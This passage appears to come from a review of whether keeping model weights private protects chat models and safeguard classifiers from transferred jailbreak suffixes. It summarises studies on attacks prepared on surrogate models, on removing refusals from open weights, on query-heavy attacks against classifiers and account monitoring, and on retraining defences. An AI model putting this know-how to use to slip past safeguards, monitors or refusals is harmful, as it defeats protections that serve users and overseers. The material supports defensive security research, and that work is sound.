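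The advice about siblings also matters to a company that fine-tunes a public safeguard model and keeps the fine-tuned version secret. An attacker can prepare attacks on the public model without querying the private one. *One Leak Away* treats this as a separate kind of access.

Keeping classifiers private also has drawbacks. Small developers depend on open classifiers because they cannot build their own, and outside researchers study them to find faults. McKenzie and colleagues found that the open model Gemma 2, given only instructions and a few examples, screened better than ShieldGemma, a safeguard model that its developer had fine-tuned from the same base. *Claudini* argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that publishing them mainly helps defenders. That argument is strongest for the public classifier, whose users need to know how easily it fails. It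 is weaker if a company runs a closely related private model, because outsiders can use the published weaknesses to prepare attacks on that model, while its other users gain nothing from the publication.

### What the operator keeps

A transferred attack gives the attacker only a string or an image, whereas having the weights lets them change the model itself. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply fine-tune it until it stops refusing. They can also remove its refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. The model then runs on the attacker's own computer, without safeguard classifiers or account monitoring. Attackers can also alter a model and redistribute it under its original name. None of this is possible through an interface that returns only text, so withholding weights still protects fully against these misuses, even where suffixes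 transfer well.

The operator of a closed model can also change it after an attack appears. The developer of an open model can publish a better version but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Retraining can work well against a known attack. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) found that a guard model initially cleared 75.0% of attacked inputs, and that training on similar attacks nearly eliminated this weakness. The improvement covers only the kinds of attack that the researchers listed. The training also increased the share of harmless inputs with the same form as the attack that the guard flagged, from 0.2% to 0.7%.

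Retraining a whole chat model costs more. Mazeika and colleagues took 16 hours on eight graphics cards to harden a model against GCG. That is cheap for a company, but the model had only 7 billion parameters. It scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without the training, and prompts that another language model kept refining against it still worked most of the time. An operator who patches one attack therefore loses some quality and may push attackers toward another.

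The other main advantage is monitoring, because attackers who learn from a closed system must send it many suspicious messages. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a query-only attack on deployed classifiers took between 660,000 and 800,000 queries and raised enough flags that the companies would probably have banned ordinary accounts. The paper recommends looking for patterns across many requests as well as judging each message separately. Transfer largely avoids this monitoring because the failed attempts happen on the surrogate. The operator's best chance against a transferred attack is to catch the finished message with a perplexity filter or a safeguard classifier.

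### Is secrecy weak or strong?

This evidence may suggest that withholding weights is a poor defense against transfer attacks. *Can Open Be Too Open?* argues that publishing one model may make other developers' models less safe, because attacks computed on it can transfer to them. Against the HarmBench stand-ins with little safety training, attacks computed on surrogates worked nearly as well as attacks computed on the models' own weights would have. Closed multimodal models misdescribe altered images so often that withholding their weights gives them little protection. An attacker may also need only one success, and can prepare a hundred candidates offline before sending any.

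Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except the key. Withheld weights could be seen as the equivalent of the key, but they give weaker protection. An attacker needs the exact key to decrypt a message, but can use a model that only resembles the target to produce attacks that work some of the time.

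The other reading is that withholding weights still forces attackers to use less effective methods. Transfer recovered less than half of the direct attack's gain on Llama 2 70B, the most resistant open model in the HarmBench table, and almost nothing on the classifiers that Shi and colleagues attacked. Attackers who give up on transfer must query the target, which takes time and exposes their accounts. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender doesn't need perfect robustness, only enough to make an attack not worthwhile for a realistic attacker. By that standard, withholding weights can be valuable even if some attacks transfer.

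The two readings differ mainly over which targets resemble today's closed models. Withholding weights gives almost no protection against suffixes if those models are like Mistral 7B, but it prevents more than half of what an attacker would gain if they are like Llama 2 70B. Closed-model developers invest heavily in safety training, which may make their models more like Llama 2 70B. However, Baichuan 2 13B also had extensive safety training, and transfer still recovered 62% of the strongest direct attack's gain on it. Attacks have also improved since 2024, and the loosened loss and broader search both raised transfer without any access to the target.

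A company has its own model's weights, so it can measure how much protection withholding them gives. It can run the best direct attacks, compare them with transferred ones and calculate $s$. If the direct attacks work far more often, the difference is an estimate of how much resistance to adversarial inputs the company would lose if someone stole the weights. Testing with only transferred or fixed attacks is likely to mislead the company. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted to each defense beat 12 recent defenses more than 90% of the time, although the papers that introduced those defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.
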